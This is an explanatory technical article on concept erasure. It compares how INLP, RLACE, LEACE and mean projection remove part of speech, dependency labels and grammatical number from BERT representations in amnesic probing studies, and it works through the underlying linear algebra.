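# LEACE, RLACE and iterative nullspace projection compared for erasing syntax from language model representations

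## What erasing a syntactic property means and why the method matters

Concept erasure is the deletion of information about one chosen property from the vectors that a neural network computes. To find out what a language model relies on, researchers delete a syntactic property, such as part of speech, from its vectors, run the rest of the model on the edited vectors, and measure how much worse it gets at predicting words. A large drop is proof that the model was using part of speech only if the deletion removed that property and left other information intact, and methods differ widely in how well they do this. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that began this line of work, can remove hundreds of dimensions from a 768-dimensional vector. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which came three years later, removes at most a few dozen for the same property.

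### Representations, layers and masked words

Most of the experiments use BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues describe the smaller version, BERT-base, in *BERT* (2018). It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 12 layers. Each layer computes a new representation of every token, a list of 768 numbers, by mixing in information from the other tokens. After the last layer, a final step turns the representation into a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000.

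BERT takes in the words on both sides of a position at once, so information about a word could reach the model indirectly through its neighbours and make predicting that word trivial. To prevent this, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask marker, and trained the model to recover the originals.

Researchers can run an erasure experiment with the word masked or unmasked, and the results for the same model can differ. In the masked setting, the model has to predict the missing word from its context. Syntax would help here, since a noun is likelier than a verb after "the". In the unmasked setting, the word is in the input, and its last representation still largely identifies it. Because a word largely determines its part of speech, erasing part of speech in this setting may also remove some of the information that identifies the word.

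### Four properties, one sentence

The table labels one sentence for the four properties that come up most.

| Word | Coarse part of speech (c-pos) | Fine part of speech (f-pos) | Dependency label (dep) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | DT | determiner (of "boy") | – |
| boy | noun | NN | subject (of "opens") | singular |
| with | adposition | IN | modifier (of "boy") | – |
| the | determiner | DT | determiner (of "keys") | – |
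| keys | noun | NNS | object (of "with") | plural |
| opens | verb | VBZ | root | singular |
| the | determiner | DT | determiner (of "door") | – |
| door | noun | NN | object (of "opens") | singular |

The 12 coarse tags come from *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset* (Petrov, Das and McDonald, 2011) and were designed as a small set that would fit many languages. The 45 fine tags come from the Penn Treebank, an annotated corpus of English. Petrov and colleagues mapped the fine tags onto the coarse ones, for instance merging seven verb tags into one.

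A dependency label names the grammatical relation between a word and its head, the word it depends on. The BERT experiments use 41 such labels. The property does not include which word is the head; the table shows the head in brackets only to help the reader. The labels for all three properties come from the English part of a treebank that McDonald, Nivre and colleagues (2013) presented in *Universal Dependency Annotation for Multilingual Parsing*.

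Grammatical number has just two values in English. It makes a good test case because verbs agree with their subjects. In "the boy with the keys opens the door", "opens" is singular because "boy" is, even though the plural "keys" is closer to the verb.

These properties overlap. The fine tag determines the coarse one, and the fine tags NN and NNS distinguish singular from plural nouns. An eraser that successfully removes f-pos will therefore also remove noun number, and no syntactic property can be erased without removing some other information.

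### Why decodable does not mean used

The older way to study syntax in a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from representations. A linear probe assigns each class 768 weights, multiplies them by the 768 numbers in the representation, adds up the products and picks the class with the highest total. If it does better than always guessing the same class, such as "noun", the property is linearly decodable. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to work on static word vectors in 2015. The approach spread quickly, and researchers used probes to find part of speech, dependency labels and many other properties in BERT.

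A successful probe shows that a representation correlates with a property, but not whether the model uses that property when it predicts a word. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained separately, and that the procedure never returns to the model's own task.

Belinkov's review describes two experiments that illustrate this gap. Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and trained probes to predict them. Some probes scored well by memorising each word's label. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a property, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also notes that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that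 no later computation uses. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call such an encoding spurious in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, and look instead for one that BERT needs to get agreement right.

### The amnesic argument

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to test use by intervention. They split the model in two: an encoder that turns text into a representation, and whatever comes after it and makes the prediction. They erase a property from the representation, feed the result to the second part, and compare the predictions with the original ones. The inference runs like this:

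1. The property was present in the representation.
2. The eraser removed it.
3. The eraser removed nothing else.
4. The model's predictions got worse.
5. So the model relied on the property.

A probe settles the first premise, and counting wrong words settles the fourth. The trouble is in the middle.

If the eraser removes too little, premise 2 is false, and a negative result is the most likely to mislead. Predictions may hold steady because the model is still using the part-of-speech information that the eraser left behind, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use part of speech. If predictions fall despite the incomplete removal, the error is less serious, because the test has probably understated how much the model relies on part of speech.

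Suppose instead that it removes too much. Now premise 3 is false, and the positive verdict is the one in danger. An eraser that set all 768 numbers to zero would make any property undecodable and wreck word prediction every time. By the argument above, BERT would turn out to rely on every property a probe can find. (If a heavy-handed eraser leaves predictions unharmed, on the other hand, the case against reliance gets stronger.)

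Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call the two requirements completeness and selectivity. They score an intervention by the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, so an intervention that changes nothing gets no credit for being perfectly selective. They find that methods that do better on one requirement tend to do worse on the other.

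Elazar and colleagues added two controls to address both dangers. The random control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this hurts predictions as much as erasing the property does, there is no evidence that the property mattered. In the gold-label control, they give the erased property back as explicit labels, retrain the prediction step and check whether performance recovers. If it does not, the eraser must have removed something the labels cannot replace. Recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, as they concede, because the retrained step may use the labels to make up for unrelated damage.

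Even a perfect linear eraser would leave some doubt about the middle premises. A word's position in the sentence correlates with its syntactic function, so deleting everything linearly predictive of dep also deletes some information about position. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have no separate representation of part of speech to remove.

Linear erasure also leaves in place any information that only a nonlinear classifier could detect. Later layers compute nonlinear functions and can recover some of this information, so the limitation matters more when erasing at earlier layers than at BERT's last layer, where Elazar and colleagues treat the rest of the model as a single matrix that scores words.

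### A drawing of projection

INLP, LEACE and competing methods all erase information by projection, which can be illustrated in two dimensions. If each word's representation had two numbers instead of 768, it would be a point on a plane. In this example, two nouns are at (3, 1) and (1, −1), and two verbs are at (−1, 1) and (−3, −1).

The class mean is the average position of a class, which is (2, 0) for the nouns and (−2, 0) for the verbs. The means differ only horizontally. The same pattern appears in the covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Points further to the right are more likely to be nouns, so horizontal position has a positive covariance with the label "noun", while vertical position has zero covariance with it.

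A projection flattens the sheet onto a line (or, in more dimensions, onto a smaller space), and applying it again changes nothing. Its null space is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and its rank is the number of independent dimensions that remain. In the drawing, one of the two dimensions remains, so the rank removed is 1. The projection erases the difference between nouns and verbs only if its null space contains the horizontal direction, because their means differ in that direction.

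There is more than one way to do this:

- An orthogonal projection moves each point at a right angle onto the line it ends up on. Here it sends (x, y) to (0, y), and both classes end up at (0, 1) and (0, −1).
- An oblique projection moves points onto a slanted line. Sending (x, y) to (y, y) puts both classes at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

Both projections make the classes coincide, so no probe can tell them apart, but the points move an average squared distance of 5 under the orthogonal projection and 4 under the oblique one. An orthogonal projection takes every point to the nearest spot on its own line, and *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced INLP, gave this as a reason for using one. But erasure fixes only the null space, as *LEACE* (2023) shows, so a different line can be chosen. Within each class, the points further right also lie higher up, so a slanted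 line keeps some of the horizontal spread.

The same paper proves that if every class has the same mean, or equivalently if every coordinate has zero covariance with every label, then no linear probe beats the best constant prediction under any convex loss, a broad family of ways to score errors. The converse also holds. This condition is called linear guardedness. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined it more loosely in 2020, requiring only that no linear classifier be more accurate than guessing the most common class.

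The result also puts a ceiling on how much an eraser needs to remove. Two means differ along one direction, and 12 means along at most 11, so c-pos requires a rank of no more than 11 and dep no more than 40. (Directions that repeat one another count once, which is why an eraser can receive more directions than the rank it removes.)

A trained classifier may miss the right direction. In the drawing, the line that separates nouns from verbs with the widest margin is diagonal. Projecting away the direction used by the classifier with this boundary moves the nouns to (2, 2) and (0, 0) and the verbs to (0, 0) and (−2, −2). A second classifier still gets three of the four points right, and removing its direction as well sends every point to zero. INLP works this way, so it can remove more dimensions than necessary, here two instead of one.

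### From INLP to the 2025 comparison

Ravfogel and colleagues published INLP in April 2020, mainly to remove gender bias from word vectors. It trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats. Within two months, Elazar and colleagues adopted it for amnesic probing, which they published in a journal in 2021. For a while, amnesic probing practically meant using INLP.

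In January 2022, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) showed that INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary. The paper proposed relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), which fixes the rank in advance and trains a projection against a probe that learns to recover the property.

In December 2022, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues) presented mean projection, which uses the class means directly. It needs only one projection for a property with two values, while INLP took 10 to 15 rounds on the same gender data. The paper warned that probing studies built on INLP might be misleading and recommended mean projection instead. LEACE, which appeared in June 2023, gave a formula for the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness.

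Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, were the first to run the full amnesic test, with both controls, on several of these erasers. They compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE on dependency labels and on fine and coarse part-of-speech tags, but did not test RLACE. They were motivated partly by researchers' habit of using INLP, having counted 125 citations of it since 2024 in papers that mention neither mean projection nor LEACE.

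Researchers regularly make this inference. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, treats LEACE as the state of the art and takes the change in predictions after erasure as the effect of a concept. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses LEACE to erase concepts such as negation from each of BERT-base's 12 layers, with a random control. Researchers also continue to develop new erasers, such as *MUtE* (2026), which aims to remove a concept perfectly while changing everything else as little as possible.

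The choice of eraser for studying syntax depends on four questions. Can a linear probe still decode the property after erasure? How many dimensions did the eraser remove? How much other information did it remove with them? Would a different eraser change the conclusion about whether BERT relies on dependency labels, part of speech or number?

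## Fitting an eraser by training classifiers: INLP and RLACE

INLP and RLACE both use a trained probe to work out what to delete. INLP deletes the probe's directions, while RLACE trains the deletion against the probe. INLP assumes that the directions that best predict a property are the ones to remove, an assumption some of its inventors later disproved.

### One probe after another

INLP needs a set of representations with a label for each, such as the token's part of speech. It then goes through these steps:

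1. Train a linear probe to predict the labels. Researchers mostly use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes, or logistic regression, which turns scores into probabilities. Either way the result is a matrix of weights, W, with one row of 768 numbers per class. (A property with two values needs only one row.)
2. Find the null space of W, the vectors that it sends to zero. On these vectors the probe is useless, because it gives each class a fixed score whatever the token.
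3. Project the representations orthogonally onto that null space.
4. Train a fresh probe on the projected representations. If it still does better than guessing, remove its directions as well, and carry on.

One round is rarely enough. Ravfogel and colleagues explained in 2020 that a space with hundreds of dimensions usually has many boundaries that separate the classes fairly well, so a new probe can learn another after the first is removed.

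They also proved that the product of all the projections is itself a projection, which keeps only the vectors that lie in every probe's null space. This holds because the projected data have nothing left along the deleted directions, so each new probe's weights are at right angles to all the earlier ones. Multiplying dozens of matrices builds up rounding errors, so the code instead stores each round's projection onto the rows of W, adds these matrices up, and finds the null space of the sum. The squared lengths of a vector's components along each round's rows can't cancel out, so the sum sends a vector to zero only if all of those components are zero.

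For amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues trained linear SVMs on 100,000 randomly chosen tokens. They stopped when the latest probe's held-out accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common class. For dependency labels, whose most common class covers 11.44% of tokens, the threshold was about 12.4%.

### Forty-one directions a round

INLP deletes one dimension per round for a two-valued property, so it can approach the goal gradually, but it deletes up to 41 per round for dependency labels. The table gives the number of directions INLP collected in the original study and in the rerun by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, with the number of rounds in brackets.

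| Property | Classes | Original, unmasked | Rerun, unmasked | Original, masked | Rerun, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dep | 41 | 738 (18) | 779 (19) | 820 (20) | 738 (18) |
| f-pos | 45 | 585 (13) | 765 (17) | 675 (15) | 900 (20) |
| c-pos | 12 | 264 (22) | 240 (20) | 240 (20) | 240 (20) |

Twenty rounds of 41 directions make 820, but BERT's representation has only 768 dimensions. This is possible only because the rows of a single probe can overlap. If every row were independent, INLP would remove the entire representation during the 19th round. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their masked dep run, which had 820 directions, removed all information.

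The counts also differ between studies of the same model and treebank, and the rerun didn't always need more rounds. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the differences to the probes' random starting weights and seeds. For f-pos on unmasked words, the difference changed the conclusion. Random directions almost never overlap, so removing 585 of them in the original run left the control with 183 of BERT's 768 dimensions. In the rerun, the control kept three. It is very hard to do worse than a control that deletes nearly everything, and the original finding that BERT relies on f-pos did not reproduce.

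Removing many directions doesn't guarantee success either. When *LEACE* repeated the experiment with 18 coarse tags, 20 rounds of INLP lowered the rank by 360, but a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. The means of 18 classes differ along at most 17 directions, so INLP had removed more than 20 times as many dimensions as necessary.

*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) describes a similar case outside syntax. A probe identified a text's language with at least 99% accuracy. LEACE reduced that accuracy to chance by removing 12 dimensions, while INLP removed 128 and left it at 37–50%.

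### When to stop

INLP has no built-in stopping point, so the researcher has to choose one. Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of rounds beforehand, using 35 for gender in 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors and up to 300 for gender in BERT's representations of biographies. Elazar's threshold adapts to the data but can require many rounds. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe a limit of 20 rounds alongside a threshold, although the original c-pos run went to 22. A run that reaches its limit may stop before the property is removed.

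The drawback of stopping late is that the later rounds have little to do with the property. Haghighatkhah and colleagues showed this with a puzzling result from the original INLP paper. After 35 rounds of removing gender, GloVe vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better than before, with the correlation on a standard list of word pairs rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when probes could barely find gender any more, so removing gender probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

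Haghighatkhah and colleagues kept the first eight rounds and replaced the other 27 with projections along random directions. Over 500 repetitions, the correlation averaged 0.486. The improvement came from removing dimensions, regardless of which ones. The same could happen in an amnesic test, where removing the last few hundred directions may change word prediction for reasons unrelated to syntax.

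Both Haghighatkhah and colleagues and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count unbalanced classes as a weakness of INLP. One reason is that accuracy mostly reflects the common classes. Suppose the rarest tags together make up 0.8% of tokens, and a probe labels all of those tokens correctly but guesses the most common tag for the rest. Its accuracy is less than one percentage point above the majority guess, so the property would count as erased under Elazar's rule.

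How far accuracy has to fall also depends on how common the most frequent class is. Elazar and colleagues also tested named-entity labels, one of which covers 86% of tokens. Probe accuracy started at 93.5% and had to fall only about six and a half points, which took seven rounds. For dep, it had to fall from 76% to about 12%.

### Why removing a probe's weights is not enough

The probes that INLP trains do not always find the right direction to remove, and all of this would matter much less if they did. Ravfogel and colleagues described the problem in 2022, and it is easiest to see when the probe is a linear regression.

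Suppose one coordinate of a representation holds "how noun-like the word is, plus how late it comes in the sentence", a second holds only "how late it comes in the sentence", and the two quantities are unrelated. The best predictor of nouns is the first coordinate minus the second, because the subtraction cancels the position. INLP deletes that difference. The sum of the two coordinates remains, and it still contains the noun information, mixed with more position. A second round deletes the sum, which leaves nothing of either quantity. Deleting the first coordinate alone would have removed all the noun information in one step and kept the position intact.

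In general, let X be the matrix of representations, one per row, and y the list of labels written as numbers, both shifted so that their averages are zero. The best regression weights are

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

but the direction to remove is

Xᵀy,

which is, up to a constant, the covariance of each coordinate with the label. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ does the cancelling: it takes the correlations among the coordinates into account, which helps prediction and spoils erasure. In the earlier drawing of two nouns and two verbs, Xᵀy is horizontal and the best regression weights are diagonal.

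The proof that Xᵀy is the right choice is short:

- Let P be the orthogonal projection that removes the direction Xᵀy. The projected data are XP, and their covariance with the labels is proportional to PXᵀy, which is zero.
- The best regression weights for the projected data are a matrix multiplied by PXᵀy, so they are zero as well. The regression predicts the average label for every token, and its squared error equals the variance of the labels.
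- No other projection can push the error higher, because a regression can always set its weights to zero and get exactly this error.

Removing one dimension is therefore enough. If INLP removes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy instead, some of Xᵀy usually remains, and the next probe can use it. The two directions are the same only in special cases, such as when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that INLP will eventually stop the regression from predicting y but may remove far more dimensions than necessary.

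SVMs go wrong for a different reason, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain geometrically. An SVM places its boundary to leave the widest gap between the classes, so its direction depends only on the outermost points of each class, the ones facing the gap. Two datasets with the same outer points and very different interiors give the same direction, and deleting it may mix the classes thoroughly in one and hardly at all in the other. A single projection guarantees only that every linear classifier will then get at least one point wrong, so accuracy can still be well above chance.

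Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP is optimal when the loss is a Rayleigh quotient, θᵀAθ / θᵀθ, where A is a symmetric matrix and θ is the direction a probe is trained to find. The best θ is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. Once an eraser deletes it, the next best is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, and so on, so deleting the best remaining direction k times removes the best k directions overall.

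One member of this family is partial least squares, which looks for the direction that covaries most with the label. Here A is XᵀyyᵀX, and its top eigenvector is Xᵀy. An INLP whose probe maximised covariance would therefore find the right direction in the first round. INLP does damage because it trains the probe to predict well, and repeating the process only adds to that damage. Ravfogel and colleagues compared INLP with partial least squares in 2020 and judged covariance "less suited to classification", which is true if the aim is to classify rather than erase.

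The 2022 paper gives no formula for the best projection for logistic regression, the usual choice for labels. Its evidence that INLP falls short in this case comes from experiments with RLACE.

### RLACE: training the projection against the probe

RLACE aims directly at the outcome that matters, which is how badly the best possible probe does after the projection. It looks for a probe θ and a projection P in

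min over θ, max over P, of the sum of ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ),

where xₙ is a representation, yₙ its label, and ℓ the loss, or penalty for a wrong prediction. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ and raises it by adjusting P. The projection has to be orthogonal and remove exactly k dimensions, with k set in advance. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a minimax game.

P is hard to optimize with gradient methods because it has to be a projection. These methods improve a solution by small steps, which works best when the set of allowed solutions is convex, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. The set of projections isn't convex. In two dimensions, for example, one projection deletes the horizontal coordinate and another deletes the vertical one. Their average halves both coordinates, and it isn't a projection because applying it twice quarters them instead of halving them.

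Ravfogel and colleagues got round this by allowing the averages. It is easiest to follow with the matrix Q that picks out the part to be removed, so that the eraser is the identity matrix minus Q. If Q is a proper projection, k of its eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. The relaxed version lets every eigenvalue lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so long as they add up to k. The set of all such symmetric matrices is the Fantope, and it is the smallest convex set that contains the projections. This is the "relaxed" in RLACE's name. (The paper writes the game in terms of the eraser, whose eigenvalues would add up to the full dimension minus k. But in its own example with k = 6, six eigenvalues come out near 1 and the others near 0, which fits Q.)

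Training then alternates:

1. Hold the matrix fixed and adjust the probe's weights by a gradient step that lowers the loss.
2. Hold the probe fixed and adjust the matrix by a gradient step that raises the loss.
3. Bring the matrix back into the Fantope. Make it symmetric, compute its eigenvalues, subtract the same number from all of them, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. The number to subtract is the one that makes the results add up to k. With k = 1, for example, eigenvalues of 1.3, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.85, 0.15 and 0 after subtracting 0.45.
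4. At the very end, turn the matrix into a true projection by deleting the k directions with the largest eigenvalues completely and keeping the others completely.

The last step matters because halving a direction doesn't erase it. A probe can double its weight on that direction and make the same predictions. When every eigenvalue is exactly 0 or 1, each direction is either removed completely or left unchanged. In practice, the relaxed matrices were already close to proper projections.

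Ravfogel and colleagues describe the relaxed game as convex–concave, the type with a well-behaved solution. That description seems too favorable for logistic regression, because the loss is convex in the matrix as well as in the weights, and the matrix step is meant to increase it. Even in convex–concave games, alternating steps can circle the solution without reaching it, and they did see the loss fail to settle. They therefore tested the matrix periodically and kept the version that gave the probe the highest loss. On GloVe, they ran 50,000 iterations, and every 1,000 batches they froze the matrix and trained a probe to completion against it.

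RLACE also requires choosing k, the number of dimensions to remove. Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the smallest k that maximises the classifier's loss, to limit damage to the representation. For a two-valued property, k should be 1. The right value is less obvious with more classes, but it never needs to exceed the limit set by the class means, which is 40 for dep. Some of the property stays decodable if k is too small, but a k larger than necessary makes RLACE remove other information too. RLACE must be trained from scratch for each k, whereas a 20-round INLP run also produces the 19-round result.

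### One dimension for gender

The first comparison of INLP and RLACE used GloVe again. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 words that lean most towards "he" and the 7,500 that lean most towards "she", and labelled them male-biased and female-biased. They ran each method five times from different random starting points, removing from 1 to 20 dimensions.

Before erasure, a linear SVM identified the label perfectly. This was nearly guaranteed, because the labels came from the words' positions along the line from "she" to "he". After RLACE removed one dimension, accuracy fell to almost 50%, which is chance, and removing more made no difference. INLP had not reduced accuracy to chance after removing 20 dimensions. Non-linear classifiers still recovered the label more than 90% of the time after RLACE, as expected of a linear method.

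Deleting one direction was enough to stop linear probes from detecting gender in these vectors. This contradicts Ravfogel and colleagues, who had concluded in 2020 from INLP's many rounds that dozens to hundreds of directions encode it. The number of rounds INLP needs is a poor guide to how many dimensions a model uses to encode a property, so the 738 directions for dependency labels are no evidence that BERT uses hundreds of dimensions for them.

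The number of INLP rounds needed varies even for gender. On very similar GloVe data, Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed 14 rounds to bring a two-class probe down to 50.5% accuracy, while in the RLACE paper's comparison the probe was still above chance after 20.

### Single directions in GPT-2

Fabien Roger found the same gap inside a language model. Roger intervened halfway through GPT-2's 48 layers, removing just one direction to try to erase the gender of the person in a sentence.

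Roger first took the direction from a linear classifier, which amounts to a single round of INLP. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors still got 90% right, down from 95%, and GPT-2's output barely changed. With a direction from RLACE, accuracy dropped to about 50% and the output changed much more, with GPT-2 sometimes writing "she" where "he" was appropriate. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Roger found the same pattern for the political left and right.

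Roger's first explanation mixed up the two directions because of a data analysis mistake. According to the corrected version, the classifier finds a direction along which the two groups separate cleanly but lie close together, while RLACE finds one along which they differ a lot, even if they overlap more. Roger later endorsed Haghighatkhah's explanation of why an SVM's direction is a poor choice to delete.

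Shauli Ravfogel, first author of the INLP and RLACE papers, replied that the result had surprised the inventors too. They had begun the RLACE paper to try to prove that INLP was optimal, and found that it wasn't for classification. He added that poor generalisation can't explain the result, since INLP has to remove many dimensions even to defeat probes on the data it was trained on.

The larger change in GPT-2's behaviour does not prove that RLACE had found the model's concept of gender, and Roger did not claim that it did. Even a single direction can carry a lot of unrelated information. In GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller model, RLACE picked a direction with extremely large values, and removing it affected the model's abilities on every subject.

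### RLACE and properties with many classes

RLACE was built for binary gender and tested on it in every text experiment in the original paper. The paper's only other tests, on photographs of faces, also involve yes-or-no attributes such as glasses or a smile. A follow-up, *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022), defines the game for any number of classes but again removes one dimension and tests gender. It mainly addresses non-linear probes, one of which could identify gender more than 99% of the time after linear erasure.

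RLACE can mathematically be applied to 12 or 41 classes, but no published experiment seems to do so for part of speech or dependency labels. The closest work is on grammatical number, which has two values. We therefore don't know whether the alternating steps would still find a good projection with k = 40, and success with k = 1 is weak evidence that they would. Each matrix step also requires computing the eigenvalues of the whole matrix, and for the BERT experiments Ravfogel and colleagues first compressed the representations from 768 dimensions to 300.

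Speed probably explains part of the neglect. On binary gender, *LEACE* found that RLACE came close to perfect erasure but took about 100 times as long as LEACE, so researchers who needed a linear eraser after mid-2023 had little reason to train one. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses LEACE as the state of the art. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses it to remove several syntactic features at once from translation and parsing models. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses it to measure how much erasing each concept damages every other, and repeats these measurements while training a transformation of the vectors. With RLACE, each of those erasures would need its own adversarial training run.

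## Computing an eraser in closed form: LEACE, mean projection and SAL

LEACE, mean projection and spectral attribute removal (SAL) fit an eraser without training a probe. They need only the mean of the labelled representations in each class and, for LEACE, the covariances among the 768 coordinates. All three rely on the theorem from *LEACE* that a representation linearly guards a property exactly when every class has the same mean.

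### Why equal means defeat linear probes

The theorem covers every convex loss. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two sets of class scores is never higher than the average of its values at the two sets. Logistic regression, SVMs and least-squares regression all use convex losses.

Suppose that all classes have the same mean, μ, and take any linear probe.

1. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on nouns is at least as high as it would be if every noun sat exactly at the noun mean. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality.
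2. The same is true of verbs and every other class, so the probe's overall loss is at least what it would be with every token at its class mean.
3. But the class means are all μ. With every token at μ, the probe gives all of them the same scores, which makes it a constant guess. The best constant guess does at least as well.

For the converse, one loss is enough, the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. Suppose no linear probe beats the best constant guess, which gives each class j a probability pⱼ equal to its share of the tokens. Then no small change in the probe's weights can lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class j must be zero. That slope is

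E[(pⱼ − Zⱼ) X] = pⱼ (E[X] − E[X | class j]),

where X is the representation, E stands for the average, and Zⱼ is 1 for tokens of class j and 0 for the rest. It is zero only if the mean of class j equals the overall mean.

This is the negative of the covariance between the representation and the label Zⱼ, so equal means and zero covariance are the same condition. *LEACE* also proves that this condition is equivalent to every linear function of the representation having the same average in every class.

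The theorem applies to convex losses, and accuracy is not one, so a linear rule can still be accurate after erasure. Suppose erasure leaves only one coordinate. Of ten nouns, nine are at 1 and one is at −9, while all ten verbs are at 0. Both classes have a mean of 0, yet the rule "noun if above 0.5" gets 19 of the 20 words right. Logistic regression does not learn this rule, because the distant noun would add too much to the loss. It gives every word the same score instead. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random noun above a random verb. In this example, the raw coordinate has an AUROC of 90%, although no linear probe can beat a constant guess under a convex loss.

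The guarantee also covers only the sample used to fit the eraser, so the class means will differ slightly by chance in new text. Class means that are equal over all tokens can also differ within a group of tokens. When He and colleagues used LEACE to remove an attribute from the vectors of four image models, they could still detect it among photographs that shared another label. Similarly, a researcher who erases grammatical number from all words could still detect it when looking only at nouns.

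Classes with equal means can still differ in spread, which a nonlinear probe can exploit. *MANCE* (2026) is a nonlinear eraser for two-valued properties that can use LEACE as its first step. For this reason, one version of it also deletes the two directions along which the spread of the two classes differs most.

### What an eraser has to delete

Consider an eraser of the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Let C be the cross-covariance matrix, which has a row for every coordinate and a column for every class. For dependency labels it is 768 by 41. Adding a constant changes no covariance, so after erasure the cross-covariance is simply PC. The eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when

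PC = 0,

which means that P sends every column of C to zero.

This also explains the earlier limit on how many dimensions an eraser needs to remove. Each token belongs to exactly one class, so its labels always add up to 1. A constant has zero covariance with any variable, so the labels' covariances with each coordinate add up to zero. The columns of C therefore add up to zero, which makes at least one of them redundant and limits the rank of C to the number of classes minus one, or 44 for f-pos. An eraser of this form must remove at least as many dimensions as the rank of C to succeed.

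### The LEACE formula

Many matrices satisfy PC = 0, including the zero matrix. LEACE picks the eraser that moves the representations least, measured by mean squared distance. Let μ be the overall mean and S the 768-by-768 covariance matrix of the coordinates. Then

r(x) = x − S^(1/2) Π S^(−1/2) (x − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula has five steps:

1. Centre the representation by subtracting μ.
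2. Whiten it by multiplying by S^(−1/2). The new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
3. Apply Π, the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of S^(−1/2)C. This keeps only the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the labels.
4. Unwhiten that part by multiplying by S^(1/2), which puts it back into the original units.
5. Subtract it from x.

(If some combination of coordinates never varies, S has no inverse. LEACE then uses a pseudoinverse and leaves that combination alone.)

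Whitening shows why no other affine eraser makes a smaller mean squared change. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, which we can rotate so that the first few hold all the covariance with the labels. An eraser must set the weights on those first few to zero, but the other weights can take any value. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. This sum is smallest when the remaining weights stay the same, as they do in the formula.

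This argument applies to each of the 768 coordinates separately, so making one more accurate never makes another less accurate. *LEACE* uses this to prove that the same eraser is optimal for every squared distance that comes from an inner product, including those that weight some directions more than others.

LEACE can also be understood as two steps. The first uses an orthogonal projection to remove the directions in which the class means differ. The second uses least squares to predict each original coordinate from what is left, and the predictions become the new representation. This restores as much of the original as the remaining coordinates can linearly predict, but a linear probe still can't detect the property, because those coordinates have zero covariance with the labels.

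For a property with two values, the formula connects directly to the two directions from the discussion of INLP. Let c be the covariance of each coordinate with the label (Xᵀy, up to a constant), and let β be the weights of the best linear regression, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. If S has an inverse, LEACE becomes

r(x) = x − c · βᵀ(x − μ) / βᵀc.

LEACE uses β to measure how noun-like a token is, then subtracts along c. INLP with a regression probe uses β for both steps, and mean projection uses c for both.

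### Mean projection and SAL delete the same space at right angles

Haghighatkhah and colleagues defined mean projection for two classes. It subtracts one class mean from the other to get a direction w, then removes each vector's component along w. For n classes, they used n − 1 projections. For example, to remove a three-way distinction between feminine, masculine and neutral words, they used two directions, the neutral mean minus the feminine mean and the neutral mean minus the masculine mean.

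For syntax, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues instead used one direction per class, the class mean minus the mean of everything else. These one-versus-rest differences span exactly the space that an eraser has to delete. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* gives a short proof. The overall mean is an average of the mean of class j and the mean of the rest, weighted by pⱼ and 1 − pⱼ, so the class mean minus the overall mean is 1 − pⱼ times the one-versus-rest difference. Column j of C is therefore that difference multiplied by the positive number pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), so the two point in the same direction.

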